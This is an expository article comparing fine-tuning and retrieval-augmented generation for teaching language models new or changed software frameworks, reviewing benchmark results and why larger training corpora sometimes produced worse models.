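# Fine-tuning versus retrieval for teaching language models a new software framework, and why more training text can hurt

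## What a model must learn about a new framework, and the ways to teach it

A software library is a collection of ready-made code that programmers call from their own programs. A framework is a larger library that also determines much of the structure of the program that uses it. A library's API (application programming interface) is the set of functions and classes it offers for outside use, though many papers also call a single such function "an API". Large language models write good code for popular libraries because their training text contains many examples of it. But that text ends at some date, so it doesn't cover new libraries or changes to existing ones after that date. It also omits libraries that companies keep private.

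The two main ways to give a model the missing knowledge are fine-tuning and retrieval. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, which changes its weights, the numbers that training sets. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged. It searches the documentation for relevant passages and puts them in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Researchers have compared the two methods on plain facts and on real code libraries. In some of these experiments, training on more text about the subject produced a worse model.

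### What there is to know

Take an invented library, `tidelog`, which processes readings from tide gauges and came out last month. One line averages a record over ten-minute intervals:

```python
tidelog.resample(log, every="10min", how="mean")
```

A programmer writing this line needs the function's name, its import path and its signature, which gives the arguments, their order and their defaults. The programmer also needs to know that `tidelog` expects missing readings to be blank, because tide gauges often record them as -999. Suppose the manual mentions this rule once, on a page about file formats, and `resample` does not check.

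All of this is framework knowledge, and the documentation, source code and usage examples that contain it form the knowledge corpus. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) divides knowledge about a single function into four parts: its name and signature, usage examples, a description of its behaviour, and its source code. The parts overlap, but none replaces the rest. The signature of `resample` shows that `every` exists but not that `"10min"` is a legal value. An example shows the value but may leave out an optional argument, and the -999 rule might appear in neither the signature nor the example.

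### How a model gets it wrong

A language model writes code one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far. If the training text never mentioned `tidelog`, the probabilities still have to go somewhere, and they go to names and arguments that are common in similar libraries. The output looks like competent code:

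```python
tidelog.average_by_time(log, minutes=10)             # no such function
tidelog.resample(log, freq="10min", how="mean")      # no such argument
tidelog.resample(raw_log, every="10min", how="mean") # runs, but averages in the -999s
```

Models make similar errors with real frameworks. *KOCO-BENCH* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters (trainable numbers), on frameworks newer than its training data. In one task, the model called `compute_kl_divergence` and several related methods on a controller object from a reinforcement learning framework, but the object has none of these methods. In another, it combined two sets of scores without following the framework's convention that one set has a score for each token and the other has a single score for each whole answer, and the program crashed. Invented calls were the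 most common type of error, and together with invalid arguments they made up about a third of all failures. Violations of data rules came next.

Knowing the signature is not always enough, either. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that passed only one argument to `ndonnx.where`, even though the signature in its prompt showed three required arguments. In another case, the prompt stated that at least one input to a multiplication had to be a special array type, and the model left out the conversion.

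When a library has changed since training, the problem is instead that the model's knowledge is out of date. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functions that maintainers remove or deprecate (mark for removal), functions whose name, arguments or return type change, and new functions. If version 1 of `tidelog` had called the argument `freq` and version 2 had renamed it `every`, the line with `freq` above would be an accurate recollection of the outdated version.

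Recent large models have this problem too, in a milder form. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov et al., 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, without tools, on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on stable ones. Extra reasoning time, tested on three models, raised the scores, but the gap still widened towards newer releases. When the models chose the wrong function, it was most often a real one from the same library, unlike the inventions in KOCO-BENCH. This is probably because every model has seen a great deal of NumPy, while the KOCO-BENCH frameworks were new to the model.

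Cipollone and colleagues argue that teaching a model a new framework still matters now that coding agents can look things up. An agent's model writes hundreds of calls per file in a single pass, and it searches the documentation only where it recognises a gap in its knowledge. An outdated call that still runs does not reveal such a gap. The argument is good for these calls and for the -999 readings. It is weaker for `average_by_time`, which crashes with an error message that an agent can act on. The team did not test complete agents.

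### Putting the knowledge into the weights

Continued pre-training is the simplest kind of fine-tuning. It repeats what the model's makers did in the first place, on new text. Jiang and colleagues join all the files of a framework's corpus in random order, put a separator between files, and cut the result into pieces of equal length, 2,048 tokens in their standard setting. The training program then goes through the pieces five times and nudges the weights so as to reduce

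$$-\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$. The sum is small when the model gives a high probability to each token that really comes next. Jiang and colleagues label this method SFT, the usual abbreviation for supervised fine-tuning, although their training text contains no requests and no answers.

For `tidelog`, the training text would include the manual page and source code for `resample`. After training, the model should give `every` a higher probability when it has just written `tidelog.resample(log, `. But it may still not use `resample` when a user asks for ten-minute averages, because the training text contains no user requests.

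Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in the proper sense trains on pairs. The request $x$ might be "average this tide log over ten-minute intervals", and the answer $y$ is the correct line of code. The quantity to reduce becomes

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

so the model practises the very step from request to code that it will later have to perform. The difficulty is to find the pairs. Hardly anybody has published code that uses a new library, and for a private one there may be none outside the company. Researchers therefore get a language model to write them. In one of their experiments Jiang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write a plausible request for each function in the corpus, with the function itself as the answer. Zhang and colleagues start from the documentation and generate both halves, then run the code and discard what fails, because a model that does not know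 the library will write `average_by_time` into its own training data.

The choice between raw files and pairs is a choice of training text. Which weights to change is a separate decision, and either sort of text can go with either answer. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. For a matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA uses

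$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank, and it is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. $B$ starts out as all zeros, so that at the beginning of training $BA$ is zero and the model behaves exactly as before. Training then changes only $A$ and $B$. (In practice a constant factor also scales $BA$.) When training is over one can add $BA$ to $W_0$ once and for all, and the model runs as fast as it did before.

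The saving is large. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, contains 16,777,216 numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of LoRA parameters for a matrix as the rank times the sum of its inputs and outputs. At rank 16, the setting in KOCO-BENCH, that is

$$16 \times (4096 + 4096) = 131{,}072,$$

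or about 0.8% of the full matrix. Doubling the rank doubles the count. At rank 1 it would be 8,192.

With a rank of 16, $A$ reduces the 4,096 numbers entering the matrix to 16, and $B$ expands those 16 again, so every change the adapter makes at that point is computed from just 16 numbers. Hu and colleagues expected this to be enough because they supposed that adapting a model to a task needs only a simple change to its weights. They tested the idea on tasks such as classifying sentences, summarising conversations and writing database queries. Those tasks differ from learning that an argument is `every` and not `freq`, along with several thousand other details just as arbitrary. The formula doesn't show how many such details an adapter can hold, and a rank of 16 does not mean it can hold sixteen.

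Both full fine-tuning and LoRA can cause forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skill through further training. LoRA leaves $W_0$ intact, so removing the adapter restores the original model. While the adapter is in place, though, it acts on every input, including requests unrelated to tides.

### Putting the knowledge into the prompt

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) takes its name from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their version trained parts of the search system and the language model together. The common version today trains nothing, and it has five steps:

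1. A program cuts the corpus into chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into passages of 100 words. For code it makes more sense to cut at the boundaries of functions and classes, as Jiang and colleagues do, so that the whole of `resample` stays together.
2. The program builds an index, a data structure that makes the chunks quick to search.
3. When a request arrives, the program turns it into a query and scores the chunks against it.
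4. The program inserts the $k$ chunks with the highest scores (the "top $k$", often five) into the prompt beside the request.
5. The model writes its answer with those chunks in view.

The scoring usually works in one of two ways. BM25 is a formula from the older science of search engines, and it compares words. For a query with terms $q$ and a chunk $D$, the score is

$$\sum_{q} \mathrm{IDF}(q)\,\frac{f(q,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|D|/\overline{|D|}\right)}.$$

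Here $f(q,D)$ is the number of times the term occurs in the chunk, $|D|$ is the chunk's length, $\overline{|D|}$ is the average chunk length, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants. IDF (inverse document frequency) is a weight that is larger for rarer terms. The word `tidelog` occurs in nearly every chunk of the manual, so it adds little to a chunk's score, while `resample` occurs in only a few and adds a lot. A match adds less in a long chunk than in a short one, and the tenth occurrence of a word adds less than the second.

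The alternative is to search by embeddings. A small neural network turns the query and each chunk into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program then picks the chunks whose vectors are closest to the query's. This helps with a request like "one smoothed reading every ten minutes", which shares almost no words with a manual page about resampling a log. BM25 is better suited to queries that contain an exact name. Jiang and colleagues build their BM25 queries from the name and parameters of the function the model must write, and they also run a variant with embeddings.

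If the search succeeds, the prompt contains the line `resample(log, every, how="mean")`, and the model can copy the argument instead of recalling it. The -999 rule is on another page, so the search must find that page too. The other four chunks may describe neighbouring functions that look just as suitable. Because retrieval doesn't change the weights, the program must run a new search for every request, and the model must read the results each time.

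A less common method is kNN-LM (k-nearest-neighbour language model), proposed in *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019). It needs no training. The program stores every token of the corpus together with the vector that the model computes for the text before it. To predict what follows `tidelog.resample(log, `, the program finds the stored vectors nearest to the current one and mixes the tokens that followed them, here `every`, into the model's own prediction.

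### How the experiments keep score

There are many correct ways to write most programs, so comparing a model's code with a reference solution word by word is a poor test. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, run the code instead. Each task comes with unit tests, small programs that feed in inputs and check the results, and an attempt counts only if it passes all of them. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model makes $n$ attempts and $c$ of them are correct, the estimate for the task is

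$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If three of ten attempts succeed, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 92%. In many of the library experiments, the model always takes the most probable next token instead of sampling randomly, and it makes one attempt per task. Pass@1 is then the share of tasks it solves.

On hard tasks, pass@1 can be so low that two methods are difficult to tell apart. Jiang and colleagues therefore also report the average pass rate, which is the share of tests passed in each task, averaged over the tasks. If a model passes ten out of ten tests on one task and five out of ten on another, its pass@1 is 50% and its average pass rate is 75%. The average pass rate changes more readily than pass@1. Chen and colleagues avoid this measure, which counts tests passed by code that nobody could use, and code that ignores the library may still pass the easy tests.

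A model can pass every test without knowing the library. Zhang and colleagues noticed that models solved some of their tasks by writing the needed function from scratch. A model could likewise write its own code for ten-minute averages instead of using `tidelog`. To detect this, Liu and colleagues use a monitor that checks whether the program calls the library function being tested.

The results also depend heavily on what information the model is given during the test. In closed-book testing, it answers from its weights alone. For example, the signature test in LibEvoBench gives the model only a function's full name and a version number, and the model must write out the arguments. In oracle-context testing, the experimenters put exactly the right documentation in the prompt, which rules out bad search as a cause of failure. If a model fails on `resample` closed-book but succeeds with oracle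 context, it lacked the information. If it still fails with the documentation in the prompt, either it cannot use the information or the documentation is incomplete.

Studies differ in what they count as "the right documentation." In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, oracle context consists of the signature and a description of each function the task requires. The fullest version in NovelAPIBench adds usage examples and source code. A poor result with only signatures and descriptions is therefore weak evidence of what a model could do with a worked example.

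### Four ways a corpus can grow

Saying that more data helps or hurts is ambiguous, because a training corpus can grow in at least four ways.

A larger training text can contain more distinct facts, as when `tidelog` grows from 40 functions to 4,000, each with its own name and arguments. At some point the trained parameters may be unable to store any more, and recall drops for all the facts. This is called capacity saturation. A small LoRA adapter would probably reach it before full fine-tuning does.

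More training text can contain more rewordings of each fact. For example, the argument `every` might appear in the manual, a tutorial, a worked example and an answer to a user's question. The library is no bigger, but the model has more ways to connect a request to the right call.

More training text can mean more repetitions of the same text, either because files are duplicated or because the training program makes more passes over them. A twentieth pass over a manual page adds no information. It can only make the model memorize the same text more strongly, which may have side effects.

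A larger training set can also contain more text that is of little use for the task, such as licence notices, build scripts, lists of old bug fixes, and internal helper code that users never call. This text takes up training steps and changes the weights just as useful text does.

An experiment can separate some of these. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on between 1 and 3,000 question-and-answer pairs that it could not answer before. In some runs they add 1 or 10 rewordings of each question. In others they add 1 or 10 facts the model already knew for each new fact, to try to limit forgetting. Ten new facts make 110 training examples with either ten rewordings or ten known facts added for each. A corpus of 110 new facts would be the same length but contain eleven times as much to learn.

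So with the same model and training method, adding new facts to the training text can hurt even when adding rewordings of existing facts does not. This difference is hard to see in real frameworks, because a bigger one tends to have more functions, more examples and more clutter all at once. Jiang and colleagues report that fine-tuned models did worse on frameworks with larger corpora, but they measure size in tokens, which does not distinguish between these kinds of growth.

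## The first direct comparison: encyclopedia facts and recent news

The usual advice is to retrieve facts rather than train them into the model. *DKL* (2026) calls retrieval the "de facto method" for adding knowledge from a particular corpus, even though the paper proposes a way of fine-tuning. The advice comes largely from a December 2023 experiment at Microsoft. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) supplied the same Wikipedia text to the same models through retrieval and through fine-tuning, then compared the exam scores.

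They defined knowledge as such a score. For a model $M$ and a set $Q$ of $N$ multiple-choice questions, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{M,Q} = \frac{\#\{q_n \mid M(q_n) = c_n\}}{N},$$

where $c_n$ is the correct answer to question $q_n$. With $L$ options per question, guessing gives $1/L$ on average, so a model has some knowledge of the subject if it scores higher than that. Knowledge injection is any procedure $F$ that takes the model and a relevant corpus $B_Q$ and raises the score:

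$$M' = F(M, B_Q) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathcal{L}_{M',Q} > \mathcal{L}_{M,Q}.$$

Fine-tuning and retrieval are two choices of $F$, so the definition measures both by exam score. But anything else that raises the score also counts as knowledge under this definition, such as a better sense of which options look right.

### Exam subjects and news

The models were Llama 2, Mistral and Orca 2 (an instruction-following version of Llama 2), each with 7 billion parameters. One group of questions covered anatomy, astronomy, college biology, college chemistry and prehistory, and came from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. The models' training data probably included much of this material already. The other group concerned events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 wrote four questions about each Wikipedia passage on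 these events and chose the two most specific. After a manual check, 910 questions remained.

Fine-tuning meant continued pre-training on the raw passages, split into 256-token pieces, for at most five epochs. For retrieval, an embedding search added up to five passages before the question. The test program appended each answer option to the question and chose the one the model gave the highest probability, so the models never wrote an answer themselves.

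On the exam subjects, retrieval beat fine-tuning in 28 of the 30 combinations of subject, model and prompt style. On average, fine-tuning added about 1.5 percentage points and retrieval about 6. However, each retrieval score is the highest of five scores on the same exam questions, one for each number of passages from one to five. With three passages every time, the average gain is only about 3.6 points.

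The news questions gave a much clearer result (percent correct, where guessing gives 25):

| | Mistral | Llama 2 | Orca 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.1 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| Base model with retrieval | 87.5 | 58.5 | 87.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the passages | 50.4 | 21.9 | 51.1 |
| Fine-tuned on paraphrases as well | 58.8 | 39.2 | 56.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the passages, with retrieval | 81.0 | 32.6 | 82.0 |
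| Fine-tuned on paraphrases, with retrieval | 83.0 | 52.0 | 82.6 |

Fine-tuning on the plain passages helped two models slightly but made Llama 2 do worse than guessing. Combining fine-tuning with retrieval was worse than retrieval alone for every model. Even with retrieved passages in its prompt, the fine-tuned Llama 2 did worse than the original did without them.

For the paraphrase runs, GPT-4 reworded each passage ten times. For all three models, accuracy rose with every increase in the number of rewordings, probably because memorising one sentence doesn't enable a model to answer a question phrased differently. But these runs also trained on many times more text, and Ovadia and colleagues did not compare them with an equal amount of plain repetition. The rewordings weren't always different, either. Two of the three they print for a passage about the International Emmy Awards are identical.

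### What the design favoured

Every news question had a passage that answered it, and the search covered only those passages. Ovadia and colleagues mention this as a reason retrieval did so well. The setup fairly tests what a model does with the right passage, but it makes finding that passage easy.

The multiple-choice format also allowed some guessing. One question asked for a key issue behind the 2023 car workers' strike and offered cafeteria food, dress codes, stagnant wages and factory colour schemes as answers. This helps explain how Mistral scored 48% on events it had never read about.

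The most serious limit is that the fine-tuning used only raw text. The team left out SFT because earlier work had found that it improves how a model answers more than what it knows. Two of the team, Ovadia and Brief, later tested that assumption with colleagues in *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), which asked open-ended questions about 23 invented companies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 4.2% after continued pre-training on the company documents, and 17.7% when the training text included a hundred rewordings of each document. After SFT on the same facts, rewritten as requests and answers, it scored 81.8%, though the original model scored above 95% with the right document in its prompt. The 2023 raw-text result is therefore weak evidence about fine-tuning in general.

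Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, nearly repeated the 2023 experiment, using events from 2024 and adding SFT. Their three models of about 7 billion parameters each scored 32 to 39% after continued pre-training, 65 to 75% with retrieval and 81 to 88% after SFT. SFT beat retrieval, which reverses the usual ranking. But the training questions covered the same events as the test questions, and the fine-tuned model answered through an extra output layer that could only pick an option, so it may have learned what right options look like as well as what happened in 2024. A run trained on questions about unrelated events would have measured that effect, but the study did not include one.

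### Obscure subjects and imperfect search

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024), in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, tested twelve models, ranging from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, on short open questions instead of multiple-choice ones. The questions, such as which city a person named Lisa Miller was born in, were about people, places and works with Wikipedia pages, many of them rarely visited. For fine-tuning, a language model turned the opening summary of each page into question-and-answer pairs, which were used instead of raw text.

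Retrieval still beat fine-tuning by a wide margin. On PopQA, one of three question sets, Mistral 7B scored 21% unaided, 31% after fine-tuning and 80% with the right summary in its prompt. The 80% figure assumes perfect search. With a real search system, which ranked the right summary first for 59% of the questions, Mistral scored 60%, still about twice its fine-tuned score. Search worked best for the most obscure entities, probably because few other pages mention them.

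Fine-tuning and retrieval worked better together here than in 2023, at least in small models. With perfect search, adding fine-tuning to retrieval raised the score in 20 of 21 cases for models of up to 3 billion parameters, but lowered it in 10 of 15 cases for models of 7 billion or more. Small models may gain more from practice at answering short factual questions because larger models can already do this.

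Soudani and colleagues also found an early case where more training text produced a worse model. One of their two question generators produced over twelve times as many question-answer pairs as the other, but of lower quality. The model trained on the larger set did worse in every comparison. Because the two sets differed in quality as well as size, this isn't evidence that size alone does harm.

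### One fact, several kinds of question

These experiments mostly asked for a fact in the form in which the text or the training pairs gave it. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *FineTuneBench*, varied the question instead. They used the commercial services with which OpenAI and Google let customers fine-tune their models, at default settings apart from the number of passes. Each model trained on 50 to 150 question-and-answer pairs, for up to 30 passes. The experiment had no retrieval condition, so it can't rank the two methods. The OpenAI models scored as follows (percent correct):

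| Test question | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: same as in training | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| News: reworded | 98 | 66 | 56 |
| News: date moved to the future | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Invented people: yes/no inference, before training | 38 | 63 | 57 |
| Invented people: yes/no inference, after training | 45 | 54 | 61 |
| Medical guidelines: advice for a described patient | 54 | 36 | 30 |
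| scikit-learn: state the new name | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| scikit-learn: write code with the new name | 18 | 6 | 6 |

The spread makes sense if training mainly strengthened the link between a specific question and a specific string of words. A reworded question keeps the names and has the same answer, so the link often still produces the right response. (For the news questions, Wu and colleagues also changed the instruction before the question, which may explain some of the drop in accuracy.) Changing the date keeps nearly all the wording but makes the trained answer wrong. A model that had learned that the temperature at a baseball game in September 2024 was 103 degrees gave the same answer for September 2030, when it should have declined to answer.

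The yes/no questions require the model to reason from the fact it learned. Having learned that an invented person weighs 189 pounds, the model must work out whether that is over 150, and the training pairs contained no such step. The medical questions are probably easier because, as Wu and colleagues suggest, the model already knows the plausible treatments and only has to shift its choice among them.

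The code questions come closest to learning a changed framework. Wu and colleagues invented new names for functions and classes in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o correctly stated that the function `chi2` was now `chi_squared`, but when asked for a line of code it wrote `chi2_stat`, which is neither the old name nor the new one. Writing code differed from the task it had been fine-tuned on, and its earlier training favoured the old name. A model fine-tuned in this way on `tidelog` might correctly state that the argument is `every` and then write `freq` in a program.

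Google's Gemini 1.5 models learned almost none of the news, people or code pairs, even when tested in the exact wording used in training. Their scores are therefore better evidence about Google's fine-tuning service at its default settings than about fine-tuning in general. OpenAI did not disclose its training method either, so it's hard to say why the smallest of its three models often did best.

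### Damage to other abilities

The fall in Llama 2's score in 2023, even with the passages in its prompt, suggests that training can damage a model's ability to use text it is given. Soudani and colleagues found a clearer case in StableLM 2, a 1.6-billion-parameter model. With the right summary in its prompt, it answered 76% of the PopQA questions. This rose to 82% after fine-tuning with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in compressed form, but fell to 33% after full fine-tuning on the same pairs. Full fine-tuning gave the better closed-book score, 26% against 22% with QLoRA, so anyone comparing the two on that test alone would have chosen the model that was much worse at using documents.

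Bohnet, Dangovski and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation*, measured forgetting more directly, on Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. They compared full fine-tuning and LoRA with in-context learning (putting worked examples in the prompt). After full fine-tuning on 64 examples of labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, the model learned the skill, but its accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell to zero. With LoRA at rank 4, it learned the skill and kept its general knowledge. With 512 or more examples, LoRA caused forgetting too.

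Bohnet and colleagues recommend prompts for facts and fine-tuning for skills, but their fine-tuning experiments tested only skills. They relied on earlier work for the claim that retrieval is better for facts. The total forgetting also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Bohnet and colleagues' highest rate for full fine-tuning was twenty times the highest that Ovadia and colleagues tried in 2023. At a tenth of that rate, Gemma avoided the severe forgetting but failed to learn the labelling. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a smaller learning rate can greatly reduce the damage from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A smaller rate does not always prevent damage, though, since Llama 2 got worse even at the lower rates that Ovadia and colleagues used.

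### Manuals for which retrieval added nothing

In August 2026 an experiment on industrial documents gave nearly the opposite of the 2023 result. For *Industrial-Instruction*, Bakhtiari, Bashiri and colleagues (2026) collected 906 technical documents from Panasonic and had a language model write multiple-choice questions from them. Each question had five options, several of which could be right, and an answer counted only if it named all the right options and no others. Full fine-tuning on 12,557 of these questions raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on 1,000 others from 28.5% to 41.7%. Adding retrieval left the original model at 28.5% and brought the fine-tuned one to 42.0%. With questions written by Claude Opus 4.6, fine-tuning raised the score from 41.6% to 56.4%, and retrieval again added nothing.

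Conditions that favoured retrieval in 2023 were missing here. The test had 200 questions of each of five types, and the documents state the answers for only two types, or 400 of the 1,000 questions. For one of the other types, the generator was instructed to write questions that the document could not help to answer. Retrieval should still have helped with those 400 questions, but the search may have missed the right pages, or the model may have used them poorly. An oracle-context run would have separated these explanations.

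Fine-tuning had much better conditions than in 2023. It used question-and-answer pairs from the same generator as the test, in the same format and about the same documents. A model could learn from these pairs how many options the generator usually marks as correct. Scores on FailureSensorIQ, a benchmark about sensors and equipment failures, provide some evidence of this. Its questions served as style examples for the generator, but it does not draw on Panasonic's documents. Training on the Claude-written questions raised the score from 34% to 49.6%, which is hard to explain by knowledge of Panasonic products. But training on the other set lowered it to 27%, so the evidence is mixed.

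LoRA had no effect in this experiment, with scores staying between 28.2% and 28.7% at ranks from 8 to 64. Bakhtiari and colleagues are probably wrong to conclude that LoRA cannot change what a model knows. Yang and colleagues used LoRA at rank 16 for their SFT runs, which gained over 50 points, and Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets. A properly trained adapter should at least have learned the question format, so poor training settings seem a more likely explanation.

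Full fine-tuning produced a gain of about 14 points, but it remains unclear how much of that comes from knowledge of the manuals. One way to find out would be to train on questions from half of the manuals and test on the other half. Any gain on the second half would have to come mostly from the format.

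## Eleven frameworks, and the finding that larger corpora were learned worse

Most of the experiments on encyclopedia facts, news and manuals asked a model for short answers, but programmers need working code, which draws on many pieces of framework knowledge at once. Jiang and colleagues tested this with KOCO-BENCH, a benchmark built from eleven real frameworks. Fine-tuning hardly changed how much code the model got right, and fine-tuned models scored lower on frameworks with larger corpora. They concluded that more training text about a domain can hinder learning it. The data are too limited to support that conclusion, and they compare different frameworks rather than different amounts of text about one framework.

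### What the benchmark asks for

Jiang and colleagues chose popular frameworks that appeared on GitHub in March 2024 or later. The training data for their main test model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, ends in February 2024, so it should not include these frameworks. The knowledge corpora average about 77,000 lines, and the largest has about 400,000.

The team also collected 25 projects that other programmers had built with these frameworks. From these they picked 131 important functions, and the model had to write the body of each one from a description and the signature. The functions have an average of 8.6 unit tests each.

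One of the functions subtracts a penalty from the scores of a language model in training. The framework, VeRL, stores these scores under named keys, so the original code reads them from `data.batch["token_level_scores"]`. It later calls `kl_ctrl.update` with two named arguments. Qwen invented `compute_kl_divergence` and similar methods for this function, but its code would probably have failed even with the right methods, because it read the scores from `data.token_level_scores`.

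This makes pass@1 a coarse measure of what a model has learned. If a function depends on ten such details and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, independently, it gets all ten right only 3% of the time. Training that raises the 70% to 80% raises the chance of getting all ten right to only 11%. The functions are also long, averaging 52 lines with a maximum of 346, so a model can fail for reasons unrelated to the framework.

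Five of the eleven frameworks have only code tasks: VeRL and Open-R1 for reinforcement learning, smolagents for building AI agents, RAG-Anything for building retrieval systems, and TensorRT for making trained models run faster. The other six, which are for robotics and Huawei's Ascend chips, have only multiple-choice questions, 107 in total.

### Better answers, but not better code

By default, the team trained a separate model on each framework's corpus and tested it on tasks for that framework. Both full fine-tuning and LoRA here mean continued pre-training on the raw files. The scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, in percent, were:

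| | Code: pass@1 | Code: average pass rate | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.5 | 15.5 | 19.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 6.5 | 13.4 | 29.7 |
| LoRA | 6.5 | 13.0 | 26.7 |
| Retrieval (BM25) | 7.4 | 18.9 | 30.3 |
| kNN-LM | 6.0 | 13.3 | 25.4 |

Every method improved multiple-choice scores, and full fine-tuning came within a point of retrieval, so five passes over raw files taught the model something about the frameworks. The gain may be slightly overstated, though. Jiang and colleagues removed every question that three small models all answered correctly, and one of those models was the same Qwen model. The filter therefore removed only questions that the original Qwen had got right, which lowered its score relative to any altered version of it.

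No method improved pass@1 on the code tasks. KOCO-BENCH's questions and code tasks are about different frameworks, so its results can't show whether the models learned facts but could not use them in code, as happened when Wu and colleagues renamed functions in scikit-learn. The models may instead have learned more about robotics and Ascend chips than about VeRL.

The comparison between retrieval and fine-tuning is also uneven. The retrieval system could search the framework's corpus and the rest of the code in the project that the function came from, while the fine-tuned models had trained only on the corpus. Many functions in a large project call helper functions from the same project, which the framework's documentation doesn't describe. Some of retrieval's lead in average pass rate may therefore come from access to the project's code.

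### Eight functions each

The drop from 7.5% to 6.5% after fine-tuning sounds like mild damage. But these are averages over four domains with equal weight, and the domains differ greatly in size. For the models and methods in the table, every pass@1 score in model optimization is a multiple of one eighteenth, so this domain probably has 18 functions. By the same reasoning, the agents domain has 52 and the retrieval-systems domain has 8, which leaves about 53 for reinforcement learning. The percentages then correspond to these numbers of solved functions:

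| Domain | Functions | Base model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Retrieval | kNN-LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 53 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Agents | 52 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Retrieval systems | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model optimization | 18 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 131 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 7 |

The base model and both fine-tuned versions solved about eight functions each. Full fine-tuning gained two functions in reinforcement learning and lost one each in agents and model optimization. The average dropped only because each domain has equal weight, so a function in model optimization moves it by 1.4 points and one in reinforcement learning moves it by 0.5.

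Even a real difference of one point would be hard to detect here, because the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) is about 2 points for a success rate of about 6% on 131 functions. The benchmark also gives some odd rankings among untrained models. Without documentation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.1%, lower than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, although by count it solved about nine functions to Qwen's eight.

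Jiang and colleagues also ran each method ten times per function with some randomness in the choice of tokens. This gives a steadier estimate, and it changes the ranking (percent, with the same equal weights):

| | Single attempt | Average of ten attempts | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.5 | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 6.5 | 6.6 | 11.7 |
| LoRA | 6.5 | 5.5 | 10.2 |
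| Retrieval (BM25) | 7.4 | 6.9 | 14.5 |
| kNN-LM | 6.0 | 7.1 | 7.9 |

Averaged over ten attempts, full fine-tuning did better than the base model in all three domains where either solved anything, and kNN-LM went from last place to first. The base model's earlier lead was probably partly luck, since it solved four model-optimization functions in its single attempt but averaged 2.6 over the ten.

The clearest gain was on smolagents, where the base model solved 2 of the 52 functions at least once in ten attempts and the fully fine-tuned model solved 9. Training on raw files had apparently taught the model something useful for these tasks, though the model could not apply it reliably. The extra attempts were on the same 131 functions, so they can't show whether the gain would carry over to other projects.

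### Other ways to train and search

Training settings mattered about as much as whether the model was fine-tuned at all. Jiang and colleagues compared the standard training pieces of 2,048 tokens with pieces of 4,096 and 8,192, and concluded that length made little difference. Pass@1 was 6.5%, 6.0% and 7.0% respectively, but that one-point range is as large as the drop they report for fine-tuning. The average pass rate rose from 13.4% with the shortest pieces to 16.3% and 16.5% with the longer ones, both above the base model's 15.5%.

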